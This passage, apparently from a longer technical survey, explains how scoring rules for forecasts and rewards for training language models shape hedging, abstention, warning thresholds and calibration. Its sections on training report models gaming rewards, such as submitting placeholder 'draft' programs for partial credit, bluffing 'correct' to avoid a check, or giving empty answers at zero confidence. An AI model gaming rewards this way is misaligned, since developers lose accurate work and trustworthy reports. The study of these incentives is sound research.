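Suppose the agent chooses how many claims to write and its reward is the total of their grades. With grades of 1, 0.5 and 0, every additional claim with some chance of success raises the expected total, so the agent should write as many as it can. With grades of +1, 0 and −1, a claim that is more likely to miss than to hit lowers the expected total. If the reward is the average grade instead, the agent should write only its safest claim.

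Counting only hits doesn't fully solve the problem either. The agent could claim that at least one large chipmaker will report higher revenue this year. If that has a 98 per cent chance of being a hit, it beats both claims in the table under all three ways of counting. The State of AI Report notes that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". It makes riskier predictions to avoid this, which lowers its success rate. A model in training has no reason to do the same, because its grade doesn't depend on how surprising the claim was. The second step matters because a developer who had listed only the bold and the vague claim would have concluded that counting hits was safe.

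### How much credit makes hedging pay

The simplest case is a yes-or-no event on which the agent has three options. It can claim that the event will happen, claim that it won't, or hedge with something like "it may well happen". A correct claim earns one point, a wrong claim earns none, and a hedge earns h points either way.

If the agent believes that the event has probability p, claiming Yes earns p on average and claiming No earns 1 − p. The hedge is therefore the best response when

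h > max(p, 1 − p)

The right-hand side is the agent's chance of being correct if it picks the likelier side, and it can't be lower than one half.

| Credit for a hedge | Beliefs at which the agent should hedge |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None (a tie at exactly 50%) |
| 0.6 | Between 40% and 60% |
| 0.7 | Between 30% and 70% |
| 0.9 | Between 10% and 90% |
| 1 | All, except for a tie at complete certainty |

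If a scorecard counts partials as hits and the grader gives every hedge a partial, the scorecard belongs in the last row. The agent then can't raise its score by doing research, because a hedge gets full marks whatever the evidence.

In practice a grader won't reward every hedge. If it gives 0.7 points to 80 per cent of hedges and nothing to the rest, the average credit is 0.56, and hedging has a higher expected score than a definite forecast only when the model's probability for the event is between 44 and 56 per cent. A developer applying the formula therefore has to measure both how often the grader gives credit for a hedge and how much it gives.

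Half credit looks harmless in this case because one of the two answers always has at least a 50 per cent chance. With more than two possible answers, even the most likely one may have less. Suppose the question is which of eight companies will have the highest-rated model at the end of the year, and the agent gives the favourite a 35 per cent chance. Naming the favourite earns 0.35 on average, while answering "one of the leading American companies" earns 0.5 if that gets half credit. Hedging for half credit earns the most on average whenever the most likely answer has less than a 50 per cent chance.

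The claims an agent writes for itself are usually of this kind. Even if an acquisition is nearly certain, a precise claim must also get the buyer, price and date right, and each of these requirements lowers the chance of a hit.

With n possible answers, the most likely one has a chance of at least 1/n, so hedging never has a higher expected score than guessing that answer if a hedge earns 1/n or less. That limit is 0.2 with five answers and close to zero for an open-ended question. But a scheme that gives no credit for a hedge rewards guessing even when the agent knows almost nothing.

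### Grading that teaches guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument about language models in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), whose peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. The paper traces part of the problem to tests that give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. On these tests, "I don't know" always scores zero while a guess might score a point, so abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

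Of ten popular tests of language models that they examined, nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". Their proposal is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state a confidence threshold in the instructions. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

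p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) The instructions should state the threshold because a model can then adjust to it. If they don't, a cautious model and a bold one each do better under different penalties, and no single model can be the best under all of them.

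The calculation is similar for other schemes. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns a, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (a + L)/(1 + L). With +1 for right, −1 for wrong and 0 for abstaining, the threshold is 50 per cent. This is equivalent to the half-credit scheme, with abstention in place of the partial.

### What happens when models train on such rewards

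No published experiment appears to have trained a forecaster on hit, partial and miss verdicts. Turtel et al. and Ye et al. trained their forecasters with proper scores on stated probabilities. The nearest evidence comes from models that answer questions with known answers and may say "I don't know". These experiments are cleaner than one using a forecasting scorecard would be, because abstentions are easy to recognise and answers can be checked at once.

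In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to answer factual questions with retrieved documents to consult. Before training, the model answered 48.8 per cent of the test questions correctly and 43.5 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 7.7 per cent. They first tried a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. Right answers rose to 60.3 per cent, but abstention almost disappeared and 39.5 per cent of answers were still wrong. When they instead gave abstention a reward of 0, the model abstained on 24 per cent of the questions, wrong answers fell to 19.4 per cent, and right answers fell slightly.

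The difference comes from groups in which no answer is right. If one attempt is wrong and another is "I don't know", the first reward gives both −1, so GRPO favours neither. If abstaining scores 0 instead, "I don't know" is above the group's average and becomes more likely. On a set of very hard questions, the model trained with 0 for abstaining abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while the model trained with the first reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

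Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The formula above gives the threshold for each reward, and abstention rises with the threshold, as expected. Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of 0 strikes the best balance, but they judge this by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, a measure with the same weights as that reward. If the evaluation gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would come first, with about 52 points to 49.

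Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found a much sharper response in one of their two models. They trained both on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for "I don't know":

| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite (2 billion parameters) abstained | Qwen (4 billion parameters) abstained |
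|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

The models' accuracy explains much of the difference. Before training, Granite answered 46.8 per cent of the questions correctly, so answering everything would earn it −0.06 on average. That falls between the abstention rewards of −0.25 and 0, where its behaviour changed. Qwen was right 67.5 per cent of the time, so answering everything would earn it 0.35, slightly more than the highest reward for abstaining. The same scorecard can therefore lead a weak model to abstain while a stronger one keeps answering.

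The test set had only about 100 questions, but a change from 0 to 100 per cent is far too large to be chance. Granite's last result is probably not the best response, because with a reward of 0.3 a model should still answer any question on which it is more than 65 per cent sure, and Granite was presumably that sure of some.

In other experiments by Jha and colleagues, the reward had little effect. Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" on mathematics problems before training, so the algorithm had no abstentions to reinforce, and the model never abstained afterwards. Once they had taught it to abstain by example, the same reward of −0.25 led to 81 per cent abstention. On the medical questions, a version of Granite prepared in the same way abstained on 4 to 8 per cent of questions, whether the reward was −0.5 or 0.1. The best response is the behaviour that a reward favours, but a model's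 initial behaviour may be too different for training to produce it, or training may hardly change the model.

Developers can also vary the scoring from question to question. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), some questions had no answer, so abstaining was correct on those and a mistake on the others. When the researchers did not penalise mistaken abstentions, the model refused many questions it could have answered. A full-point penalty worked better than a half-point one. A developer of a forecasting agent could similarly give no credit for a hedge on questions where the evidence clearly favours one side, but would need a way to identify those questions.

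*TIAR* (2026) bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed, from +1 if they all fail to −1 if they all succeed. The threshold stays at 50 per cent, but the gap between the expected rewards for answering and abstaining grows on both sides of it, so the model has more to gain from choosing correctly.

### Partial credit for a poor answer

Abstaining openly is honest, but a forecasting scorecard can also give partial credit to an answer that only looks like a real attempt. A programming experiment comes closer to this second case. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training a small model to write programs in Lua. A program that passed every test earned 1 point, and one that ran without an error but gave a wrong result earned 0.2. During training, the points from partial credit rose faster than those from full credit. The model often labeled its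 program a "draft" and ignored the problem, for instance by only printing "0". After training, it solved fewer problems than a model trained without partial credit.

A placeholder program that prints "0" is certain to score 0.2. A real attempt scores 1 if it passes, 0.2 if it runs but gives a wrong result, and nothing if it crashes. The placeholder therefore has the higher expected score when the real attempt is more than four times as likely to crash as to pass. On a hard problem that the model would solve 5 per cent of the time, a 20 per cent risk of crashing makes the two equal, and any higher risk favours the placeholder.

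Partial credit can also help a model learn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared two ways of grading model outputs that were supposed to satisfy two constraints: half a point for each constraint, or one point only for satisfying both. When a model was much more likely to satisfy one constraint than both, half credit could make it get stuck giving mediocre answers. But in some cases where one constraint was much easier than the other, the model learned both quickly with half credit, even where all-or-nothing grading failed.

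How much credit a forecasting scorecard gives for partly correct claims should depend on what the model can already do. A model that can barely produce a checkable claim may benefit from some of that credit, since it has few hits to learn from. Once the model regularly produces claims that are either hits or clear misses, the same credit mainly rewards vagueness.

### When the best response predicts the result

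In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested whether comparing expected payoffs predicts where training ends. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short program and decides whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns r points if software confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b points without any check.

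On a program with a bug, the model can bluff by answering "correct" and receive a reward of b for certain. It can also try to find the bug, which succeeds with probability p and earns r. Trying has the higher expected reward if pr is greater than b. Answering "correct" here is like making a vague claim that a grader can never mark as a miss.

In seven conditions, including logic problems, two programming models and school mathematics with the option of "I don't know", Bottman and Oblomkov trained models at ratios above and below 1. No run above 1 ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. In six of the conditions, they found a ratio at which honesty collapsed. In four of these, the switch lay in a range that included 1, and in the other two it lay slightly below 1. Some of the ranges are wide, and for both programming models the switch could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2.

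The models that stayed honest below 1 had become better at the task during training. To confirm that this mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at the model's initial success rate. The expected reward started out the same but no longer rose as the model improved. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five models with the real check stayed honest, while all nine with the lottery collapsed. The probabilities in the third step of the calculation therefore need to be updated as the model learns.

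This also gives developers a way to lower the reward safely. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on logic problems with a high reward for honest attempts, then cut the reward to a level that had been too low for the untrained model. In three runs, the model gave the honest answer on at least 67 per cent of the relevant problems throughout. When they used the low reward from the start, that share fell to between 4 and 15 per cent before partly recovering.

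Rewarding one verdict too heavily caused a different problem. At a ratio of 3, both programming models became good at reporting bugs but recognised only about half of the correct programs, compared with 80 and 74 per cent before training. Updates on one program had shifted the model's verdicts on others. If the same happens with forecasts, a large bonus for bold claims could make an agent bolder on questions where it has little evidence, even though caution is the best response there.

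The school mathematics runs illustrate this with a scheme like the one Kalai and colleagues propose. Bottman and Oblomkov gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model answered about 70 per cent of the problems correctly. With a penalty of about 9 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 90 per cent, it ended up abstaining on nearly everything, even though it should still have answered the problems it was almost certain to get right. With a penalty of about 3 points, or a threshold of 75 per cent, it kept answering.

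A model that always abstains may be unable to recover. If all the answers in a GRPO group are "I don't know", they earn the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of this collapse as a caveat to the case for penalising errors. Its preferred repair is related to earlier work in which the model always had to answer and report its confidence. The reward in that work combined correctness with a Brier score on the confidence. The theory requires correctness to have more weight than the Brier score.

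Bottman and Oblomkov also found that the internal activity of collapsed models still distinguished provable statements from unprovable ones. Before training the model on the logic problems, they had fitted a simple classifier to predict from its internal activity whether a statement could be proved. After training, they applied the same classifier to ten models that had learned to answer "provable" almost every time. Given one provable and one unprovable statement at random, the classifier ranked them correctly in 92 to 99 per cent of cases.

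## When the forecast must be a category

In the last section, a grader sorted forecasts into categories after the event, but sometimes the forecast itself has to be a category. A harbour master has to close the port or leave it open, and a company that uses an agent to watch for new export controls may want either an alert or silence instead of a daily probability. The agent then has to turn its probability into one of a few outputs, and its best choice depends on how those outputs are scored.

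If a forecaster gives a storm a 30 per cent chance, neither "storm" nor "no storm" matches that belief, so propriety doesn't settle how to score the answer. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability Revisited*, credit the meteorologists Murphy and Daan with a solution from 1985. The designer states a rule for turning probabilities into categories, which Murphy and Daan called a directive. A score is consistent with the rule if following the rule gives the forecaster the best expected score. The designer should therefore choose the rule first, based on what users need, and then look for a score consistent with it.

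### Two categories

Suppose a missed event costs a and a false alarm costs 1 − a, where a is between 0 and 1, and correct forecasts cost nothing. (Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so they may as well add up to 1.) If the event has probability p, the expected costs are

warning: (1 − p)(1 − a)

no warning: pa

Warning is cheaper when pa is greater than (1 − p)(1 − a), which expands to 1 − a − p + pa. Subtracting pa from both sides leaves

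p > 1 − a

With a = 0.8, the penalty for a miss is four times the penalty for a false alarm, and the expected penalty is lowest if the model warns whenever the probability is above 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.14 for a warning and 0.24 for silence. At 10 per cent, it is 0.18 for a warning and 0.08 for silence.

The user can calculate the value of a from their own costs. If sandbags cost $2,000 and prevent $10,000 of flood damage, an unnecessary warning wastes $2,000. A missed flood costs the owner a net $8,000, which is the $10,000 of damage minus the $2,000 they would have spent on sandbags. The ratio of these two losses is one to four, so a is again 0.8.

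A developer can also start with an existing score and work out the rule it implies. The percentage of correct forecasts penalizes misses and false alarms equally, so a is 0.5 and a forecaster scores best by warning only when the event is more likely than not. The percentage is consistent with that rule, but few people would want a tornado warning service to follow it.

### Several ordered categories

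Many services have more than two warning levels. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) treat each boundary between levels as a separate yes-or-no question and add up the penalties. They call the resulting scores fixed-risk because the probability needed for a warning is the same in every case. The designer chooses the boundaries, a weight for each, and a single value of a.

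In their rainfall example, the boundaries are 50 and 100 millimetres in a day, a is 0.75, and errors at the upper boundary count four times as much. The penalties are:

| Forecast | Up to 50 mm falls | 50 to 100 mm falls | Over 100 mm falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy rain | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Very heavy rain | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

If 120 millimetres fall without a warning, the forecaster has missed both boundaries and receives a penalty of 0.75 for the lower one and 4 × 0.75 for the upper one.

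The forecaster should choose the highest category for which the chance of that category or a higher one is more than 1 − a, here 25 per cent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance to the lowest range, 10 per cent to the middle one and 30 per cent to the highest. The expected penalty is 1.20 for no warning, 1.05 for "heavy rain" and 0.85 for "very heavy rain". The forecaster should therefore issue the strongest warning, even though most likely no warning will be needed.

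The weights determine how much an error at each boundary counts when a developer compares two forecasters, but they never change this rule. If *a* differed between boundaries, a forecaster's best answers could be "above 100" and "not above 50", and no category fits both.

Taggart and colleagues applied these penalties to two years of daily forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. An automated system and the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, had nearly the same average penalty, but they erred in opposite directions. Misses made up 87 per cent of the automated system's penalty and 49 per cent of the official forecasts' penalty. Very heavy rain fell 114 times, while the official forecasts warned of it 219 times and the automated system 48 times.

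The score also showed poor calibration. The official forecasts would have scored 7 per cent better if the threshold for a warning had been a stated probability of 34 per cent instead of 25, which suggests that their probabilities of heavy rain were too high. The automated system would have scored 3 per cent better with a threshold of 16 per cent, so its probabilities were too low.

A designer may want to penalise near misses less, for instance when 101 millimetres fall after a forecast of 50 to 100. Taggart and colleagues show how to do this consistently, by making the penalty grow with the distance between the observed amount and the boundary, up to a limit. This discount changes the best response, so the designer also has to restate the rule for choosing a category. If misses and false alarms have equal costs, the forecaster should name the category that contains the median of the possible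 amounts when there is no discount, and the category that contains their average when there is a discount with no limit.

### Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists learned the importance of such calculations from an early embarrassment. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published results for a trial in which he had predicted whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the totals:

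| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6 per cent of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time.

Finley's forecasts were still useful. A tornado followed 28 per cent of his tornado forecasts, compared with less than 1 per cent of the others. But forecasting a tornado raises the expected percentage correct only if the chance of one is above 50 per cent, well above the 28 per cent he achieved. With a = 0.8, each miss carries a penalty of 0.8 and each false alarm 0.2, so his 23 misses and 72 false alarms give a total penalty of 32.8, while never forecasting a tornado gives 40.8. Finley's forecasts have the lower total for any a above 0.72.

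Gilbert proposed leaving out the 2,680 easy cases and dividing the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives Finley 0.23. Meteorologists still use this measure for rare events and call it the critical success index. The probability above which a forecaster should warn to get the best score depends on the forecaster's record so far. Taggart and colleagues calculate this threshold by dividing the hits by the sum of the misses, the false alarms and twice the hits. The threshold is 19 per cent for Finley's record and lower for a less skilful forecaster.

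Performance targets can move the threshold even more. For its fire weather warnings, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims each year to catch at least 70 per cent of events while keeping false alarms to at most 40 per cent of warnings. Taggart and colleagues calculate that a well-calibrated forecaster could start the year by warning whenever the chance of an event is above roughly 30 per cent. If late in the year the forecaster has caught plenty of events but raised too many false alarms, the best way to meet the target is to warn only when an event is nearly certain.

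### Equitable scores

The philosopher C. S. Peirce also replied to Finley in 1884, proposing a score equal to the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted minus the share of tornado-free cases with a false alarm. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores 0 − 0, and one who always does scores 1 − 1, so both get zero. Random guessing also gets zero on average.

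In 1992 Gandin and Murphy named this property equitability. A score is equitable if all constant and all random forecasts have the same expected score. Hogan and colleagues make a good case for it. If two random forecasters can have different expected scores, then a forecaster with a little skill can rank below the higher-scoring one, and could improve its score by ignoring the weather data and predicting the event at random with a better-chosen frequency. Finley's score of 96.6 per cent is an example.

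Peirce's score achieves equitability by weighting errors according to how rare tornadoes are, which ignores how much harm each error does to the people who get the warnings. A tornado forecast gains 1/51 if a tornado comes and loses 1/2,752 if it doesn't, so it is worth making when p/51 is greater than (1 − p)/2,752. This means p must be above 51/2,803, or 1.8 per cent, which is how often tornadoes occurred. Because tornadoes are that rare, the score treats a miss as 54 times as bad as a false alarm.

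Taggart and colleagues object that this could cause many more false alarms and wear down public trust. The forecaster also doesn't know how often the event will occur in the period, so the best threshold keeps changing as events occur. Slides by Kluepfel describe a similar difficulty at the US National Weather Service, which calculated the penalties of an equitable score from whatever sample of forecasts the user had selected, so small samples produced volatile scores.

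In August 2026 Taggart and Loveday extended this analysis to a wide family of equitable scores in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*. For rainfall, they compare the forecaster's probability of exceeding each possible amount with the usual probability for the place and season. A crossing point is an amount below which the forecaster thinks exceedance is at least as likely as usual, and above which it is no more likely than usual. If there is only one crossing point, it is the best forecast under every score in the family. If there are several, the score's weights determine which one is best. Peirce's threshold is the yes-or-no version of this result, where the best response is to forecast the event when it is more likely than usual. Taggart and Loveday also give an equitable score outside the family whose best response need not be a crossing point.

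### Rain in dry places

The most widely used score in this family is SEEPS, short for Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space. Rodwell, Richardson and Hewson designed it at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts so that they could average rainfall scores across very different climates, and described it in *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP* (2010). Its three categories are dry, light rain and heavy rain. A day is dry if at most 0.2 millimetres fall, and the line between light and heavy rain is set for each place and month so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain.

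The penalties depend on the local climate. Where 85 per cent of days are dry, the penalty is 13.33 for forecasting a dry day when heavy rain falls and 1.11 for forecasting heavy rain when the day is dry. Where only 10 per cent of days are dry, the penalties for the same two errors are 2.22 and 5.71. Rodwell and colleagues consider this desirable because it encourages developers to build models that can predict every category, including the locally rare ones.

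The effect on a forecaster's choices is easy to calculate. Taggart and Loveday consider a forecaster who gives a 40 per cent chance to a dry day, 50 per cent to light rain and 10 per cent to heavy rain. Under the SEEPS formula, the expected penalties in three climates are:

| Share of days that are usually dry | Forecast "dry" | Forecast "light" | Forecast "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
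| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

With identical beliefs, the forecaster should say "dry" in the wet climate, "light" in the middling one and "heavy" in the dry one.

Taggart and Loveday also imagined a band of showers crossing nine places, from very dry to very wet. The forecaster gives each place a 65 per cent chance of rain, a 2.5 per cent chance of more than 10 millimetres, and an expected rainfall of 2.9 millimetres. Under another equitable score from the family, the best forecast ranges from 11.6 millimetres in the driest place to zero in the wettest. Under SEEPS, the best forecast is more than about 6 millimetres in the drier places and a dry day in the wetter ones. Under a fixed-risk score with a = 0.5 and the same categories, the best forecast is nearly the same in all nine places.

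This matters for model development as well as for human forecasters. Rodwell reports in *Developments in precipitation verification* that an advisory group recommended SEEPS as one of the new headline scores for the European Centre. Researchers also use SEEPS to evaluate machine-learning weather models. According to Taggart and Loveday, it in effect rewards a model that produces somewhat too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones.

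### The dispute over hedging and bias

Supporters of equitable scores argue that all unskilled forecasts deserve the same score. Taggart and Loveday agree that constant and random forecasts have no discrimination, meaning they don't separate days when an event happens from days when it doesn't. But they reply that calibration is part of skill too. Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says 30 per cent every day is a better forecaster than someone who always says 90. Taggart and Loveday suggest using the best constant forecast for the application as the baseline. This answers the demand for equal scores, though a developer comparing forecasters still needs to check that each one beats that baseline.

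Another argument concerns bias. Gandin and Murphy worried that ordinary scores encourage forecasters to choose the middle category too often, and Rodwell and colleagues write that equitability encourages forecasts to be distributed like the observations. Taggart and Loveday tested this in a simulation with perfectly calibrated beliefs. When the forecaster had to give a single number, forecasts of the mean varied less than the observations, as Gandin and Murphy feared, while forecasts of the crossing point varied more. The mean came closer to the observed distribution. With three equally common categories, forecasts based on the mean used the middle one too often, and those based on the crossing point used it too rarely.

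The disagreement over hedging is partly about what the word means. Rodwell and colleagues ask whether someone could improve the score of a finished set of forecasts by relabelling a random share of them, for instance by changing some "dry" forecasts to "light". They prove that with SEEPS, changing "dry" to "light" helps only if dry weather follows a "dry" forecast less often than it occurs overall. Relabelling between other neighbouring categories helps only if the forecasts are similarly poor, so SEEPS is hard to hedge once the forecasts have been made.

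The older meaning of hedging, which Brier had in mind, concerns the forecaster's choice before the event. Taggart and Loveday accept the proof about relabelling but point out that it doesn't cover this choice. The forecaster in the table above, who says "heavy" with a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain, would gain nothing by relabelling. On a strict reading, any forecast of a single category is a hedge unless the forecaster is certain. Taggart and Loveday therefore recommend describing the best response instead of calling a score resistant to hedging, which is also more useful to someone training a model.

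### Coarse reports and coarse payoffs

A developer may want an agent to choose from a few probabilities, such as 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, because they are easier to read and compare. This does little harm if the developer grades the chosen number with the Brier score. Reporting r instead of the belief p adds (r − p)² to the expected loss, so the agent does best by choosing the option nearest its belief. Every belief is within 0.1 of an option, so rounding adds at most 0.01 to the expected loss per forecast, and about 0.003 on average if beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent.

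Even so, 0.003 is more than the 0.002 that separated Afifi and colleagues' trained agent from Claude Opus 4.5, so coarse reports can obscure small differences between forecasters. They also work poorly for rare events. An agent that believes the probability is 1 per cent has to report 10 per cent, which raises its expected loss from about 0.010 to 0.018. Adding options such as 1 and 99 per cent largely fixes this.

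The instructions have to match the score here too. "Choose the nearest option" is consistent with the Brier score but not quite with the log score. Under the log score, an agent choosing between 10 and 30 per cent should pick 30 once its belief passes about 18.6 per cent, slightly below the midpoint of 20.

Verbal labels can work in the same way if each has a stated range. Taggart and colleagues derive penalties for forecasts of a low, medium or high chance. With boundaries at one third and two thirds and equal weights, they are:

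| Report | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| High | 0 | 1 |

If the model's probability for the event is p, the expected penalty is p for "low", 1/3 for "medium" and 1 − p for "high". The best label is therefore "low" when p is below 1/3, "medium" when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, and "high" when p is above 2/3. "Medium" earns the same score as a hedge with two-thirds credit, but the reader learns from it that p is in the middle range.

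Coarse rewards do much more damage than coarse forecasts. If the reward is the success rate, for example, all forecasts on the correct side of 50 per cent get the same reward. If four forecasts for one question are 10, 20, 35 and 70 per cent and the event doesn't happen, GRPO pushes the model away from 70 but treats the other three alike. This reward doesn't encourage calibration, because the model's probabilities can drift anywhere on the same side of 50 per cent without changing it.

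Making a probability score equitable can have the same effect. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a score for yes-or-no events cannot be both proper and equitable if it changes smoothly with the forecast and is an average over separate forecasts. They considered propriety more fundamental. Taggart and Loveday found scores with both properties by giving up smoothness. For a yes-or-no event, their score is not strictly proper, because it depends only on whether the reported probability is above or below the event's usual frequency. If the event usually happens 2 per cent of the time, reports of 3 and 90 per cent get the same score.

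A consistent score for a single warning level distinguishes forecasts only by which side of the threshold the agent chose. When an agent can state a probability, a developer can train it with a strictly proper score and let ordinary software apply the warning rule. If users later find that false alarms do more harm than they thought, the developer can raise the threshold without retraining the model. Training on the category makes sense mainly when the agent can't output anything else.

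## Grading answers written in words

A designer lists the possible warning levels and rainfall ranges in advance, but many questions have no such list. The answer to "Who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine?" is a name, and the agent has to generate the candidates itself.

Developers usually ask the agent for a short answer and the probability that it is right. After the event, a second language model, the judge, is given the question, the true answer and the agent's answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. Researchers call this answer matching. Comparing the text letter by letter would take less computation, but it would mark "Geoffrey Hinton" wrong if the recorded answer was "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". A formula then turns the judge's verdict and the stated probability into a reward.

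### Rewarding the answer and the confidence

The Brier score alone can't serve as that formula, because an agent that chooses its own answer can get a perfect score by giving one that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they took a model they had already trained to answer questions correctly and continued the training with only the Brier score as the reward. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

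Their solution was to add a point for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the stated probability. At 90 per cent confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 30 per cent, a right answer scores 0.51 and a wrong one scores −0.09.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the extra point is worth p on average. The expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as for any other forecast, so the expected reward is

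p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

Whichever answer the agent names, its expected score is highest when it reports q = p, which makes the last term zero. The expected score is then p², which is larger for more likely answers. An agent that gives one candidate a 40 per cent chance and another 35 per cent expects 0.16 from naming the first and 0.12 from naming the second. The agent therefore does best by naming the answer it considers most likely and honestly reporting the probability it gives that answer.

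One point is the smallest bonus that guarantees this. With a bonus of half a point, an honest answer with a 20 per cent chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, so the agent would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and report a probability of zero.

The log score has this problem whatever the size of the bonus. The next table gives the expected reward for an honest report, with a one-point bonus and either score:

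| Chance that the answer is right | With the Brier score | With the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence beats any honest attempt whose chance p of being correct is below about 65 per cent. A larger bonus for correct answers lowers this threshold but never eliminates it, because the slope of the expected reward, which is the bonus plus ln(p/(1 − p)), falls without limit as p approaches zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus does remove the incentive to answer wrongly under proper scores whose penalties have an upper limit, such as the Brier score.

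One experiment compared the log score and the Brier score on a guessing game. The model was given up to five draws from a distribution with five possible outcomes, and could either predict the next draw or decline by answering "−1" with zero confidence. After training with the log score, it declined almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. After training with the Brier score, it guessed correctly 34.4 per cent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

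The log score did much less harm on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The model trained with the log score answered 59.5 per cent correctly, compared with 62.1 per cent for the one trained with the Brier score. Damani and colleagues suspect that the collapse depends on the data and the model's size. A developer could therefore miss the problem by testing only on questions that the model can usually answer.

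On HotpotQA, a model rewarded only for right answers reached 63.0 per cent accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37. The joint reward gave almost the same accuracy but an error of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 with the joint reward and 0.46 without it, so the training carried over only partly to unfamiliar material.

### Forecasting questions made from news

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied this reward to forecasting. They began with about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions for each article, and each question came with a source for settling it, a deadline and an answer format. A second model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly settle and picked the best of the rest.

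More than 40 per cent of the selected questions contained their own answer, usually because the model that wrote the questions had put it in the background text or the settlement rule. The second model rewrote those passages, and software removed any question that still revealed the answer. Of roughly 745,000 candidate questions, 52,183 remained. About 65 per cent of the answers are names of people or places. For example, one question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

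Chandak and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It could read up to five news excerpts, all published at least a month before the question resolved. On 207 questions from the Guardian, they compared three rewards:

1. One point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one.
2. The joint reward of Damani and colleagues, which Chandak and colleagues call the Brier score.
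3. The sum of these two.

The joint reward already includes a point for a right answer, so the sum counts accuracy twice and equals two points for a right answer minus the ordinary Brier loss.

Rewarding accuracy alone made the model's calibration so poor that its score on the second measure was negative, and it would have scored better by reporting zero confidence every time. The joint reward fixed the calibration but raised accuracy less, and the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40 per cent of its samples. Training on the sum of the two rewards cut that share to about 4 per cent. It also gave the highest accuracy of the three, with calibration as good as under the joint reward alone.

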